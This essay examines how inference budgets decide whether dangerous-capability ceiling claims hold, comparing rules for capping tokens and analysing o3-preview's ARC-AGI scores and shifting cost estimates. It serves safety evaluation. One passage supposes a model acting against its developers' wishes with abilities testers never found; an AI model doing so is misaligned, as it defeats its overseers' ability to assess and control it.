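# Setting the maximum inference budget by what a plausible adversary would spend

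## What a claim about a model's capability ceiling says

AI developers and outside testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or practice break-ins on computer networks, and recording how many it completes. Sometimes they report the result as a ceiling claim, a statement that the model cannot do something, such as find a certain kind of software flaw or guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure. Ceiling claims matter most in safety work, where a developer may release a model partly because testers reported that it could not do something dangerous.

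Testers stop every evaluation after a certain amount of text, number of tries or number of hours, and count the task as failed if the model has not finished. They have practical reasons to stop early. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that computing costs are soaring and that some testers get far less time with new models before release. But current models often do better the longer they work, so the stopping point affects the result. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because its budget ran out.

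### Tokens and inference compute

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Inference is the use of a trained model to generate an output from an input, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Testers usually measure it in tokens, because every token the model reads or writes takes some computation.

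The token count can be much larger than the visible text suggests. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output, so a one-word answer may take thousands of tokens. With agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps, the surrounding software gives the model a record of the work so far at each step. If that record is 50,000 tokens long, twenty steps use a million input tokens, even if the model writes only a few lines each time.

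A "one-million-token budget" means little unless the tester says which tokens count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted input, output and reasoning tokens together. Their study, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### One long attempt or many short ones

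A tester with a million tokens can spend them all on one attempt, which is called serial spending. A model looking for a bug in a program might read the code, form a guess, test it, and try something else if the guess is wrong, building on what it has already found. In parallel spending, the tester splits the million tokens into, for example, ten attempts of 100,000. Each attempt uses nothing from the others, and the tester counts the task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

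If parallel attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 65% for p = 10% and k = 10. This helps only if someone can recognise a successful attempt. An attacker trying to break into a server can easily tell whether an attempt got in, but a person with a medical question may get ten answers and have no way to choose between them. The formula also holds p fixed, whereas a shorter attempt usually has a lower chance of success, down to zero if the task needs more tokens than each attempt gets.

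McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off by splitting the same total budget over one, two, five or ten attempts. At the largest total they compared, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, was 60.6% with ten attempts and 41.7% with one. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the scores were 65.3% and 62.5%, and three of the six models, all recent, did worse with ten attempts than with one. Splitting began to help at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Reporting only the total budget therefore omits a choice that can change the score by almost 19 percentage points.

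### The capability curve

A tester who records the score at every budget along the way gets a capability curve. McFadyen and colleagues compute theirs by averaging a function S_i(t) over all attempts, where t is the budget in tokens. If attempt i first reaches its best score s_i after κ_i tokens, then S_i(t) is 0 for t below κ_i and s_i from then on.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at one task with a cap of 10 million tokens each. One succeeds after 200,000 tokens, one after 900,000 and one after 3 million, and two never succeed. The curve of success rate against token budget stands at 20% at half a million tokens, 40% at 1 million and 60% from 3 million onwards. A tester who had stopped every attempt at 1 million would have reported 40%. That score shows that the model can do at least that well, but not how well it would do with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*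 describes a score taken while the curve is still rising as "a lower bound, not the ceiling".

A curve built like this can never fall, because each attempt keeps its best score. This scoring favors the model. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a medical test where models reached a correct answer and then changed it. Counting the best answer is still right for an attacker who can check whether each answer works in practice.

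The part of the curve where more budget adds almost nothing is the plateau, and a tester who has reached it has some grounds for stopping. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still growing at the cap as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

where y is the score in percentage points. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase, assuming the curve keeps the same slope on a logarithmic axis. They count anything under 1 point per tenfold increase as "weak remaining growth", which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 of a point.

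They offer this as a descriptive convention, and it should be treated as no more than that. On FrontierMath they ran 12 problems five times each, so every curve is based on 60 attempts. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, or about 5.5 points per tenfold increase, so one lucky run is enough to stop a curve from counting as a plateau. The measure can also indicate a plateau too early. In the five-attempt example above, a tester with a cap of 2 million tokens would find no gain since 1 million and might declare a plateau, even though the next success comes at 3 million. A curve sometimes flattens because of the test set-up, for instance when a turn limit or a timeout ends the attempts before the tokens run out.

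All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Plateaus seemed more dependable in March 2025, when Toby Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that many techniques of the time seemed to reach a point where no amount of extra inference compute would help, so most of the compute might be wasted if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual amount. Had that stayed true, ceiling claims would be fairly easy to support, because a tester could run each model until its performance stopped improving.

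### The claim in full

Written out, a ceiling claim has five parts:

*Model M does not reach level L on task T within budget B under protocol P.*

M is a particular version of a model, and L is a particular score. B is the budget cap, including how the tester split it between attempts. P covers the rest of the set-up: the prompts, the tools, the feedback, and whether the model may submit a second answer after a wrong one. The claim is that y(B) is below L. Because the curve never falls, the score is also below L at every smaller budget, but it may or may not be below L at larger ones.

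Without B, the claim becomes "M does not reach L on T", which most readers will take to cover any budget. But the tester measured performance only up to B, and performance can be much higher at larger budgets. AISI estimated that one recent model could handle cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about four hours when it had 50 million. By that estimate, "cannot do two-hour tasks" was true only at the smaller budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes conditions in its definition of a capability, which covers what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

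Leaving out P causes a similar problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. With it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The change in protocol accounts for the rise to 71%, and the larger budget for the rise to 100%.

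Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, further training on relevant examples, or added compute. Raising B is only one form of elicitation, so testers who set a large budget but use poor tools can still wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because there is no principled way to check that elicitation was as good as it could be.

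### What rests on a "cannot"

Developers nevertheless make decisions on this kind of evidence. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company owes stronger safeguards. OpenAI set one at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and said it would not deploy a model past that point without sufficient protections. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that deal with them, according to AEI's *Regulating the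 Frontier* (2026).

A model below the threshold needs no extra safeguards under such a policy, so the case for releasing it is in effect a ceiling claim. In the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, this is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. Nobody can directly test the broad claim that the system cannot make attackers more capable, so the developer breaks it down into testable claims, for example that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a given set of tasks. That example specifies M, L and T. To cover B and P, the developer must also claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model.

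If that further claim is wrong, the consequences are very different from those of a bad product review. A firm that picks a coding assistant from a score taken at too small a budget may end up with the second-best tool, but it bears the loss itself and can find the mistake by trying both. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with an attack releases it with lighter protection. Any harm falls on other people, and the first person to discover the mistake may be an attacker who was willing to spend more than the testers did. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, the developer cannot effectively take the model back. Wrongly concluding that the model can help leads to a delay and some unnecessary safeguards, which are usually much easier to recover from.

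This is a reason to test with large budgets, but it doesn't determine how large, since any budget could be larger. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept a weaker standard than a true upper bound. Testers need only consider what humans could elicit from the model, provided the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this standard. They also don't accept it for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found. Goemans and colleagues also match the required effort to the threat, with limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers and much more for capable ones.

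On that view, B should come from a judgement about somebody outside the laboratory, but it is not obvious who. The candidates range from an amateur with a small subscription to a state agency whose resources are classified. It is also unclear whether the tester should state B in tokens, money or computation. As the price of a token falls, a criminal group may become able to afford a budget that only a government could afford when the model came out, so a cap in tokens and a cap in dollars diverge even if they were equal on the day of the test.

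## Four rules for choosing the cap, applied to one curve

Testers have four main ways to choose a cap. The convention rule sets it at the benchmark's usual limit. The efficiency rule sets it where the cost per success is lowest, and the plateau rule sets it where a larger budget stops improving the score. The adversary-indexed rule sets it at what a particular kind of attacker could and would spend. Testers can also publish the whole capability curve and name no cap. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model needs stronger safeguards.

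### The example

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests run alongside the security company Irregular, gives a simple illustration: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A straight line through the two points, on a logarithmic axis, is

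y(B) = 5 + 17.9 × log10(B / 2)

where B is the budget in millions of tokens and y is the success rate in percent. The slope is 17.9 points per tenfold increase, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes 40% of a set of attack tasks. The line reaches 40% at about 181 million tokens. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so $1.20 per million tokens is a cautious price for a full-length run. At that price, a 181-million-token attempt would cost about $217.

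AISI offered 5% and 30% as an illustration, the 40% threshold is invented, and nobody knows whether a real curve would stay straight between 50 and 181 million tokens. The price is probably too high, since AISI's average run cost only about $10. If every run had used its full 50 million tokens, the average price would have been 20 cents per million. At that price, the 181-million-token attempt would cost about $36. Many runs presumably ended early, so the real cost is probably between $36 and $217. The example also gives the model only one attempt at each task.

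### Convention

A tester who follows convention might stop at 2 million tokens, close to the 2.5 million per task that AISI used in its earlier work on cyber capabilities. At that cap, the model scores 5%, far below the threshold, so the developer adds no safeguards.

Keeping to a usual limit makes sense because scores from different models are only comparable at the same budget. But the usual limits were not chosen with attackers in mind, and they vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues put them at about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, 1 million for FrontierMath, and anywhere from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points on HealthBench and almost 12 on FrontierMath. The testers had to exceed the usual limits to find out that the one for HealthBench was adequate and the one for FrontierMath was far too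 low.

Limits also go out of date. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr, discusses PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine learning papers. Human researchers got four times as long as the agents. This was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models' results stopped improving after a few hours, but a model that can keep making progress for a whole day needs a different limit.

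### Efficiency

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure because an attack with a low success rate can still be cheap. In one of the company's challenges, involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, or about $224 per success. In another, where the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that when the success rate is low but the cost per success is manageable, evaluators should treat the challenge "as practically solved".

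As the cap rises, the cost per success falls and then rises again. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, which lowers the cost. Eventually the extra tokens go mostly to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or taken on a problem it can't solve, and the cost goes back up. AISI and Irregular both saw this U shape on their harder challenges, and their joint write-up suggests looking for the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending.

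The same problem comes up with computer programs that search at random and sometimes get stuck. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, uses a formula for the expected cost of a first success when the user restarts the program after a fixed time. In terms of a token cap it is

cost per success = t × (1 − p) / p + m

where t is the cap, p is the chance of success within the cap, and m is the average cost of an attempt that succeeds. The factor (1 − p) / p is the expected number of failures before the first success, and each failure uses the full t. If some attempts would never finish however long they ran, the expected cost without restarts is infinite, so restarting at some point always helps.

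If we take the success rate on the example curve as zero below about 1 million tokens, where the line meets zero, the formula gives about $47 per success at a cap of 2 million tokens, $43 at 3 million, $61 at 10 million and $155 at 50 million. The cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens. A tester who stops there reports a score of 8% and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

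But $43 is not much money. If the curve described a single task and the attempts were independent, someone with $217 could make about 60 attempts of 3 million tokens each. Their chance of succeeding at least once would be above 99%, so the 8% score would be badly misleading.

Retrying may help much less if the curve is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves eight tasks out of a hundred within 3 million tokens, and never solves the others, also scores 8%, but sixty attempts solve no more tasks than one. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) breaks average curves down into curves for individual tasks and finds that the number of tokens needed to solve any one task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. So a task that typically takes 40 million tokens will seldom be solved in 3 million, however often the model tries. A cap at the dip of the average curve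 mostly reflects the easy tasks and cuts off attempts at the hard ones too early for them to have a real chance. This is a serious fault in a safety evaluation, because the hard tasks are often the ones that matter.

### Plateau

METR follows the plateau rule when it estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. According to Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, METR runs each agent until its performance has flattened and does not worry much about overshooting, because it wants to measure the height of the plateau, not where it begins.

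Ord's December 2025 essay marks both kinds of stopping point on METR's curves. The "sweet spot" is where a model does an hour's worth of human work most cheaply. The "saturation point" is where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks it can handle by only 1%. The two points can be far apart. For xAI's Grok 4, an hour's worth of work cost $0.40 at the sweet spot and $13 at the start of the final plateau. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader asked how a company's safety testers should divide their effort between a few very expensive evaluations and a larger number that stop near one of these points. Ord replied that he didn't have much insight on that.

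The example curve has no plateau between 2 and 50 million tokens. It gains 17.9 points per tenfold increase throughout that range, whereas McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak only when it is less than 1 point. A tester who follows the plateau rule therefore cannot make a ceiling claim at 50 million tokens and has to test larger budgets. The curve must flatten eventually because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, but if it kept rising at the same rate, it would not reach 100% until about 410 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $490,000 for one attempt.

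An evaluator may also stop at a false plateau. AISI's simulated network attack *The Last Ones* would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only full completions would have seen a score of zero up to that point, and might have stopped at 10 million. Some of METR's curves also rise at the very end, because certain models did not submit their answer until the last available moment. As Ord points out, those models must have been making progress while their scores looked flat.

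AISI is trying to make the rule more reliable by defining "minimum informative budgets", which depend on whether a model has stopped solving new, harder tasks as its budget grows. These budgets have to be worked out again for each new model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so the point where last year's model levelled off is a poor guide to where this year's will.

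### The adversary-indexed cap

Under this rule, the tester sets the cap at what a person or group attacking from outside the laboratory could and would spend on an attempt. If that is $100, the cap is about 83 million tokens. The example curve is at 34% there, so the model is below the threshold. If it is $1,000, the cap is about 833 million tokens, and the model reaches 52% if the line stays straight.

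The curve crosses 40% at $217. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers into five financial tiers, the lowest of which covers everyone with less than $1,000. Many people even in that tier could pay $217 for the attempt.

| Rule | Cap in the example | Score | What the tester concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 2 million tokens | 5% | Below the threshold |
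| Efficiency | About 3 million | 8% | Below the threshold |
| Plateau | None found up to 50 million | At least 30% | No ceiling claim yet |
| Adversary with $100 per attempt | About 83 million | 34% | Below the threshold, for this attacker |
| Adversary with $1,000 per attempt | About 833 million | 52% | Above the threshold |
| Whole curve | None | 5% to 30%, still rising | Left to the reader |

The scores at 83 and 833 million tokens come from extending the line. In a real evaluation, the tester would have to run the model at those budgets or show that its curve had already flattened.

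### The argument for matching the adversary

The case for the adversary-indexed cap goes as follows.

1. The ceiling claim decides whether the developer adds safeguards.
2. Without those safeguards, harm can occur if somebody is able and willing to pay what it costs to get the dangerous capability out of the model.
3. A low score at a small budget doesn't show that the score would also be low at a larger one, unless the curve has flattened.
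4. So the test must go up to what such a person would spend, or show a plateau before that point.

The first premise is true of a safety case that rests on inability, but people also run evaluations for other purposes. A company choosing a model for its own security team wants to know what it gets for its money. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) argue for cost-aware tests of security agents because every reasoning step, tool call and data query uses up budget in real operations. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the economics of production to language models and measures the expected cost of a correct answer. A buyer can sensibly set the cap where the cost per success is lowest.

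Attackers, like buyers, want cheap successes, and if they can retry freely they will choose the cap with the lowest cost per success. A safety tester therefore has good reason to calculate that cost at several caps. On the example curve, a tester who looked only at 50 million tokens would estimate $155 per success, when an attacker able to retry could get one for $43. But this doesn't justify stopping the evaluation at the dip, because the dip is where money goes furthest and attackers may have plenty left. A gang that expects $100,000 from breaking into one particular company will pay $217 for a long attempt if the short ones keep failing.

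The second premise is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows exactly what attackers would spend. Zhang bases the tiers on the known costs of past attacks and describes the top tier, above $10 million, as preliminary because the data are sparse. A tester who refuses to estimate the figure is still assuming one. At $1.20 per million tokens, setting a cap of 2 million tokens amounts to assuming that nobody will spend more than $2.40 on an attempt. Zhang wants evaluators to write down the assumed adversary before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Other people can then challenge the assumption, which is harder to do when they are given only a token limit.

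Many cases don't need a very precise estimate of the attacker's budget either. On the example curve, a twofold error changes the score by 5.4 points, which matters only if the model is already close to the threshold. A tenfold error changes it by almost 18 points. The case in the table does need a more precise estimate, because the answer is different for $100 and $1,000.

Attackers are also limited by how many attempts they can make. Irregular contrasts criminals who try many targets and need only an occasional success with a state group attacking one sensitive system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route for good, so the state group needs a high chance of success in very few attempts and may hardly care about the cost of tokens. A tester imitating the criminals would run many attempts and look at their combined cost, while one imitating the state group would run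 a few very long attempts and look at how often they succeed. An adversary-indexed cap therefore has to include a number of attempts as well as a total budget.

The third premise seems right, but the curve only describes what the model can do with the tester's tools at today's prices. An attacker may have better tools or may wait while prices fall. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that an adversary could improve an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% by spending about $36 on eight hours of a high-end graphics processor. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. In the table, the attacker with $100 is only 6 points short of the threshold. If the price per token fell by a little more than half, the same $100 would pay for 181 million tokens and the claim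 would be false.

A cap exactly at the adversary's means thus leaves no margin. Irregular proposes adding a buffer but doesn't say how large. One could base it on how far prices are likely to fall while the claim is in use. A tenfold buffer would raise the $100 cap to $1,000, which would change the conclusion from below the threshold to above it. For a model with published weights, the claim stays in use indefinitely, so no finite buffer for falling prices is certain to be enough. A buffer in tokens also can't fully make up for poor tools.

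Testing at a high cap can be expensive. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set of short cybersecurity challenges would cost at most about $77,000 with a cap of $217 per attempt, which a large developer can easily afford. A cap of $1,000 could raise the bill to $355,000, and most testers could not afford a cap modelled on a state with $10 million to spend on one target. Testers can save some money on repetition. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The tool addresses how much testing to do overall, not how long each attempt may last, but the savings could go towards a higher cap. If testers still cannot match the adversary's budget, their result is a lower bound on the model's capability, and they cannot yet claim it as a ceiling.

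### When plateau and adversary disagree

If the curve flattens before the adversary's budget, the plateau rule and the adversary-indexed cap give the same answer. The tester can stop at the plateau, and the claim also applies to attackers with larger budgets. It still holds if token prices fall, because extra tokens don't help an attacker past the plateau. A well-supported plateau is therefore the better kind of evidence when a tester can get it.

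The rules give different results when the curve is still rising at the adversary's budget. Under the plateau rule, the tester has to continue, possibly at great expense, to measure abilities that the attacker could not afford. With an adversary-indexed cap, the tester can stop, but the resulting claim is narrower. "This model stays below 40% for anyone spending up to $100" does not cover a better-funded group, and the tester needs to check it again when prices change. No rule requires further spending once the score has passed the threshold, because the tester can no longer claim that the model stays below it.

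A plateau also has to hold for the way the attacker would spend the money. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens with a single attempt. But when the researchers split the largest budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best, the average score rose from 50% to 78%. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked would get all of that gain.

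### Publishing the whole curve

A tester can avoid choosing a cap by reporting the score at every budget. Noam Brown argued for this in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, Brown also proposes that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use of compute. METR (2026), in a note on measures of model ability, likewise treats the score as a function of the money, time or tokens used.

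A full curve gives information that a score at a single cap leaves out. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends matter for safety, because the high end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low end how accessible misuse is to people with little money. Two models might both reach 40% at $217, but if one already reaches 30% at $2 and the other only 5%, the first is a much greater concern in the hands of amateurs. A tester who published only the scores at an adversary's maximum budget would report the two models as equal.

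Still, the developer has to decide whether to add the safeguards, and that requires picking a point on the curve. The largest budget tested is also a cap, even if nobody calls it one. The tester can publish the curve and mark on it the budget of each adversary considered, along with the buffer. A reader who thinks the likely attacker has $1,000 rather than $100 can then check the result at that budget, or see that testing stopped short of it.

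## The o3 results on ARC-AGI: one model, two budgets, three prices

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published two scores for a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles, and 87.5% on the same puzzles with about 170 times as much inference compute. Over the next year the foundation raised its estimate of the larger run's cost tenfold, then lowered it most of the way back.

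This example is useful because the price of the same tokens changed. The scores are not evidence about dangerous abilities, since no attacker wants these puzzles solved.

### The puzzles and the $10,000 limit

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, devised the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of grids made of colored squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the software blogger Willison describes a puzzle that o3 failed. The solver had to draw lines between single blue squares and color blue every rectangle that a line crossed. Most people would work out this rule fairly quickly.

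The foundation tests commercial models on its semi-private set, which had 100 tasks in 2024. It doesn't publish these tasks, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model, so a few may leak over time.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set no limit on computation but capped the cost of a run at $10,000, or $100 per task for 100 tasks. ARC Prize set limits because a program with unlimited compute could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying one combination of simple operations after another, which would show little intelligence. It also refunded entrants only up to $2,500 to encourage them to economize. The $10,000 cap was therefore meant to reward efficiency, not to estimate what a determined user would pay.

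### What o3 scored at each budget

OpenAI chose the two budgets for the December test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the smaller run took 6 samples per task and used 33.5 million tokens in all, while the larger took 1,024 samples per task and used 5.7 billion. ARC Prize reports that the larger run used roughly 172 times as much compute, which is close to the 170-fold difference in tokens.

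The smaller run used 335,000 tokens per task and the larger used 57 million, but both used about 56,000 per sample. So OpenAI used all the extra compute to run more samples in parallel, and the test doesn't show what o3 would have done with a single attempt of 57 million tokens. The system also needed a way to get an answer from the larger run's 1,024 samples. Chollet, who wrote the foundation's post, could only guess that another model judged the candidates.

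The claim that o3-preview does not reach 85% on the semi-private set was true with a cap of 335,000 tokens per task and false with a cap of 57 million. (ARC Prize required 85% for its Grand Prize, though on a different set of tasks.) The claim that the model does not reach 90% was true at both caps, but no larger cap was tested. On the 400 public tasks, which are somewhat easier, the larger run scored 91.5%. The claim that o3-preview can solve three quarters of the semi-private tasks was true at both caps.

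If ARC Prize had tested o3 only within the budget its leaderboard allowed, it would have published a score of 75.7%, and many readers would have taken that for the model's limit. The larger run cut the failure rate by about half.

Two measurements make a poor capability curve, though. The score rose by 11.8 points over 2.2 tenfold increases in compute, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. That is well above the 1 point that McFadyen and colleagues call weak growth, but their measure uses the last doubling of the budget, and nobody reported a score at 512 samples. o3-preview may have reached 87.5% at 100 samples and gained nothing afterwards. ARC Prize wrote that performance improves with compute "at least up to this level", but two measurements can't show that the score kept improving all the way to the larger budget.

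OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, which is a legitimate use of those tasks and would count as elicitation in a safety evaluation. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it contributed to either score.

### One run at three prices

ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per million tokens. But OpenAI had not put o3-preview on sale, so the price was provisional.

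Willison recorded the first published figure, $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the 400 public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. The foundation had not yet published a cost for the larger run, but it could be calculated from the token count. At the same rate, the 5.7 billion tokens used on the semi-private set would cost $342,000, or $3,420 per task. This matches the estimate of about $3,400 per puzzle in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

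On 24 March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, then the industry's most expensive model according to Sherwood News. The figure for the 6-sample public run rose tenfold to $66,772, so the new price was about $600 per million tokens. At that price the 87.5% run cost $3.42 million, or $34,200 per task, which Sherwood News reported as up to $30,000. On 10 December 2025 the foundation switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the cost of the 87.5% run to $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

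| Price in use | Per million tokens | 75.7% run, total | 87.5% run, total | 87.5% run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | About $600 | $20,100 | $3,420,000 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had put the smaller run in first place on its leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000. At the March price of $600 per million tokens, it cost $20,100, twice that limit. Any price above about $299 per million would have disqualified it. Yet the leaderboard note that Sherwood News quoted that spring listed only the high-compute run as missing, and in April ARC Prize still described the smaller run as having been eligible. At the December 2025 price, the smaller run was well under the limit again.

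The foundation's page still mixes these prices. Its semi-private rows both use $80 per million tokens. In the public-set rows, the 6-sample run is listed at $66,772, which is the March price, while the 1,024-sample run is listed at $760,000 for 9.5 billion tokens, which is the December price. As a result, 170 times as many samples appear to cost only 11 times as much. At $80 per million tokens, the smaller public run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task instead of the listed $167. The token counts in those rows differ by a factor of 86, about half of what the sample counts imply, so at least one of them may also be wrong.

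Other accounts mixed the prices differently. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the smaller run at about $200 per task and the larger at 172 times as much, but gave the result as $3,400 instead of $34,400. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, gave $200 and $20,000, a ratio of 100. By the spring of 2025, published figures for the cost of the same computation were almost ten times apart.

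Suppose a tester had claimed that o3-preview stays below 85% for anyone who spends up to $10,000 per task. At the first price the claim was false, because the 87.5% run took only $3,420 per task. At the March price $10,000 would buy about 17 million tokens, or 300 samples, and nobody had published a score at that budget, so the claim was unproven either way. In December 2025 it was false again. If the cap had been 57 million tokens per task instead, the claim would have been false throughout, but it would not have shown who could afford that many tokens.

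### The o3 that people could buy

The public could not buy the 87.5% run at any of the three prices, and for a while only OpenAI could have repeated it, whether for $3,420 or any other sum. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that the released model had been tuned for chat and product use and that OpenAI did not offer customers the preview's level of inference compute. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. These scores do not correct the earlier ones, because both the model and the budget had changed.

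ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks, and the rest timed out or came back without an answer. It got 82% of the 37 right. Counting the missing answers as failures, which is the leaderboard's usual rule, would lower the score to about 30%, compared with 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize left these runs off the leaderboard because neither number was fair. The 82% was too high because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier, and the 30% mostly reflected how often the connection failed. An unplanned time limit had cut the attempts off, so recording the 30% would have made it look as if more reasoning lowered the score.

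### The same level for $11.64

A year after the o3-preview test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview's score at a much lower cost. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement that the newer model scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize compared this with an estimated $4,500 per task for o3-preview and called it an efficiency improvement of about 390 times.

The size of that improvement depends on which price is used for o3-preview. It would be about 290 times at the original $3,420 per task and about 2,900 times at the March 2025 figure. ARC Prize had moved to the $4,560 figure the day before it announced the comparison. The o3-pro price was probably the most reasonable of the three, since o3-pro was at least a product from the same family, but it was still provisional, so the fall in cost calculated from it is provisional too.

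The price per task fell because GPT-5.2 Pro used far fewer tokens, not because tokens became cheaper. It cost $168 per million output tokens, more than twice the $80 that the foundation now used for o3-preview. At $168 per million, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens, compared with the 57 million tokens per task in the o3-preview run.

A ceiling claim about o3-preview is unaffected, because it covers only that model, but a decision that relied on the cost of the ability is affected. Someone who concluded in December 2024 that nobody spending less than $1,000 per task could score 85% on ARC-AGI would have been wrong within a year, even with the tenfold buffer considered in the previous section. That buffer allows for falling prices on the same model, and most of this change came from replacing the model.

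### When the better run is the cheaper one

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline. A long game requires many calls to the model, so the cost depends heavily on the number of moves.

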